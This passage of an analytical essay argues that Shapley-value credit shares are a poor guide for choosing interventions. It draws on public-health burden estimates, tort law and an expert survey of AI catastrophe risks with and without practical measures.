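The formula contains the three criteria that effective altruists often use to compare problems. V is importance. The expression in square brackets measures tractability as the chance that the group solves the problem. 1/N is neglectedness, which shrinks as more people join.

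For a small group, the Shapley value is close to the counterfactual impact. With ten people and p at 1 percent, the Shapley value is 0.96 percent of V, and the counterfactual impact of one person, if the other nine will work anyway, is 0.91 percent. With a thousand people, the Shapley value is 0.1 percent of V, but the counterfactual impact is only about 0.00004 percent, because someone else is almost certain to succeed. A newcomer who expects the other 999 to carry on should use the counterfactual impact, because the Shapley value would overstate the value of joining by a factor of more than 2,000.

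Another commenter showed that a positive Shapley value can attract too many people even when nobody has committed yet. Three groups can each pay 2 for a 50 percent chance of a success worth 8. The expected net value is 2 with one or two attempts, but only 1 with three. Each group's Shapley value is one third, which is more than it would get by doing nothing, so all three join. Grilo answered that each group should compare its Shapley value per dollar with its other options instead of with doing nothing. But the groups could also compare the totals of 2, 2 and 1 and agree that one of them should stay out.

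Shapley values add up to the total, so a group that maximises the sum of its members' values is maximising the total and doesn't need to divide it. But an individual who maximises only their own share may lower the total. Manheim later agreed with a critic that the Shapley value was the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, but objected that telling people to estimate counterfactuals better doesn't teach them how to cooperate.

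### Causes do not respond to credit

The best remaining argument for the Shapley value is about incentives, since a rule for dividing credit can change how people behave even if the shares it assigns describe nothing in the world. If Alice can claim the whole impact by waiting until Bob has donated, she has a reason to wait. The Shapley value ignores who donated first, so she gains nothing by waiting.

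This argument doesn't carry over to dividing risk among causes, because misalignment, misuse and racing are not agents that can compete for credit, commit in advance or agree to a joint plan. Assigning racing 3.5 points instead of 9 doesn't change how it contributes to the risk.

The people behind the causes can respond to a grant, so a forecast of the grant's effect should include their responses. Suppose the foundation pays for work that would cut misuse by 10 percent, but governments then reduce their own spending on the problem, and misuse falls by only 4 percent. The gain drops from 0.80 points to 0.32, and racing, with a gain of 0.45 points, becomes the better target, although the Shapley shares of the present risk stay the same.

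### Attributable and avoidable burden

Public health has separate terms for dividing a harm among its causes and for preventing it. Murray and Lopez (1999), in *On the comparable quantification of health risks*, defined *attributable burden* as the difference between the present burden of disease and what it would have been if past exposure to a risk factor had been different. *Avoidable burden* is the reduction in future disease if exposure changes from now on.

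Risk shares and estimates of an intervention's effect also tend to use different baselines. Murray and Lopez distinguished four, which *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* (Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues, 2016) lists as theoretical, plausible, feasible and cost-effective minimum risk. That paper was written for the Global Burden of Disease study, which uses the theoretical minimum. *The contribution of leading diseases and risk factors to excess losses* explains that researchers use this level whether or not any existing policy could reach it.

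*Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* calls avoidable burden "arguably more relevant to policy prioritisation" than attributable burden. It says most work has nevertheless estimated attributable burden because estimating avoidable burden requires detailed forecasts of future health, and because the two are probably highly correlated.

The correlation may be weaker for causes that differ in how easily they change. The same study attributes 8.71 million deaths in 2019 to tobacco, and reports that taxes and regulation have helped reduce smoking steadily. It also attributes millions of deaths to excess body weight, but no country significantly reduced the proportion of its people with a high body-mass index between 1990 and 2019. A government with proven measures against smoking and none against obesity can't decide which to target by comparing the two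 death tolls.

Avoidable burden can be much smaller than attributable burden. *Beyond Attributable Burden*, a study of smoke from household stoves, gives two reasons: exposure or disease may already be declining, and past exposure may go on causing disease for years.

Both could apply to racing. Suppose 3 of its 9 points come from unsafe models that companies have already released, which no treaty can recover. If the race is going to ease by a third without any new policy, another 2 points will disappear anyway. If the best treaty that governments would sign halves what is left of the race, it removes 2 of the remaining 4 points, much less than racing's full share of 9. The share could also understate the treaty's effect, because if the race is speeding up, a treaty might prevent more risk in the future than racing causes today.

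Health researchers have begun to make the forecasts needed to estimate avoidable burden. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* compares the most likely future with scenarios in which selected groups of risk factors disappear by 2050. Because each scenario removes several factors together, the researchers don't have to divide the benefit among those factors. AI risk analysts could assess packages of policies in the same way, although they have no record of past catastrophes to forecast from.

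### When a division is useful

A division is still useful when people have to share a fixed sum or avoid claiming the same result twice. Sempere describes a case in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that would otherwise have gone to something half as valuable. The counterfactual impacts, measured in dollars' worth of nets, are $1.2 million and $400,000, which add up to $1.6 million even though the foundations spent only $1.4 million. The Shapley values, $1.1 million and $300,000, add up to the amount spent, so both foundations could publish them without counting any nets twice.

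Shared funds have the same need, for instance when several AI companies pay for a joint testing centre. But the shares again depend on who counts as a separate member. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead 500,000 more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity's Shapley cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the state government counts as one partner, and $2.20 if it counts as ten separate organisations, all of them necessary. The counterfactual cost is $0.20 in both cases.

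In law, the question of how to divide liability often arises only after the victim has been paid. *Does Participation Matter?* (Eggleston 2003) quotes an authoritative summary of American tort law under which each party that substantially contributed to an indivisible harm, such as a death, is liable for all of it. In a 1948 case, two hunters fired at a quail and one or both hit a third hunter. The court held each liable for the whole injury. This rule protects the victim if one party can't pay. The defendants may then have to settle how much each owes the others, and a Shapley division can help them do that.

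Shares can also help explain a risk to the public, especially when several people could each claim to have made no difference. But the shares don't have to sum to the total risk for this purpose. *Beyond Attributable Burden* credits the Global Burden of Disease studies with drawing attention to household smoke, which contributes to so many diseases that its total effect is easy to miss. Those studies used attributable fractions, which don't have to sum to the total, rather than Shapley shares.

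A comment on the post by Bentham's Bulldog shows how these uses differ from Parfit's problem. In the post, Bentham's Bulldog criticises the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a boy from malaria when his mother chose to use the bed net. The commenter replied that Wenar was asking how to share credit, while Parfit was asking what to do. A donor can accept a modest share of the credit and still be right that the boy would have died without the donation.

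### Ranking risks without dividing them

Saeri and colleagues, in a project led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, set priorities among AI risks without dividing a total risk among them. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years, each rating only those within their expertise. They estimated the probability of a catastrophe from each risk, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, both if the world continues as usual and if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures.

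| Risk | As usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10 percent and the other six at least 5 percent, so the probabilities add up to at least 210 percent. Saeri and colleagues don't try to correct this. They warn that the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. They also didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

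The second column of figures is more useful to a foundation than any way of dividing the first into shares. Concentration of power has a higher probability than competition if nothing changes, but practical measures lower it by only 7 points, against about 10 for competition. This might mean that competition is easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues caution that work to reduce it might already be under way, or that risks with a high starting probability might be able to fall further. The survey described the measures in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

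The measures also apply to all 24 risks at once, so some of the fall in the risk from competition could come from better security or safer models rather than a slower race. The survey doesn't include the cost of any measure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they left open which measures would work and how tractable each risk is, and they propose another expert survey to find out. That survey would be most useful to a foundation if it named a measure and a budget, listed the other policies already planned, and asked experts how far the total risk would fall.
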